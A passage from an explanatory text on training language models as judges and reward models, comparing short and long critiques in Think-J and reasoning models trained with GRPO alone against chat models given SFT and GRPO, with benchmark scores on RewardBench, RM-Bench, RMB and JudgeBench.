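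In Think-J, short first-stage critiques helped more than long ones. Llama-3-8B scored 80.8 with GRPO alone. Fine-tuning first on DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning lowered this to 78.7, but fine-tuning first on only the short explanation at the end of each reasoning passage raised it to 84.1. With DPO, the score rose from 79.1 to 81.4 with the full reasoning and to 83.2 with the short explanations. Huang and colleagues suggest that one key factor is often enough to decide between two answers, so long reasoning isn't necessarily more accurate.

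For models that already reason at length, Chen and colleagues skipped the supervised stage. They applied GRPO directly to models that had learnt to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and compared them with chat models that went through both stages. These are the average scores on RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB:

| Starting model and training | 7 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
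| Chat model, SFT and GRPO | 73.9 | 77.8 | 81.2 |
| Reasoning model, GRPO only | 69.2 | 79.6 | 81.5 |

At every size, the reasoning models did better on RM-Bench and worse on RMB. The 32-billion-parameter model trained by GRPO alone scored 91.8% on RM-Bench's mathematics questions. The results suggest that larger reasoning models don't need supervised training as judges, but a small one may still have something to learn from judge critiques.

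These reasoning models had already had supervised training on about 800,000 examples, so they skipped only the supervised training specific to judging. Learning to reason is not enough to make a model a good judge. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 30.5 on JudgeBench, below the ordinary chat model's 32.3 and well below J1's 42.0. Chen and colleagues did not try giving a reasoning model a short supervised stage on critiques before GRPO, and Huang and colleagues list such models as future work for Think-J.
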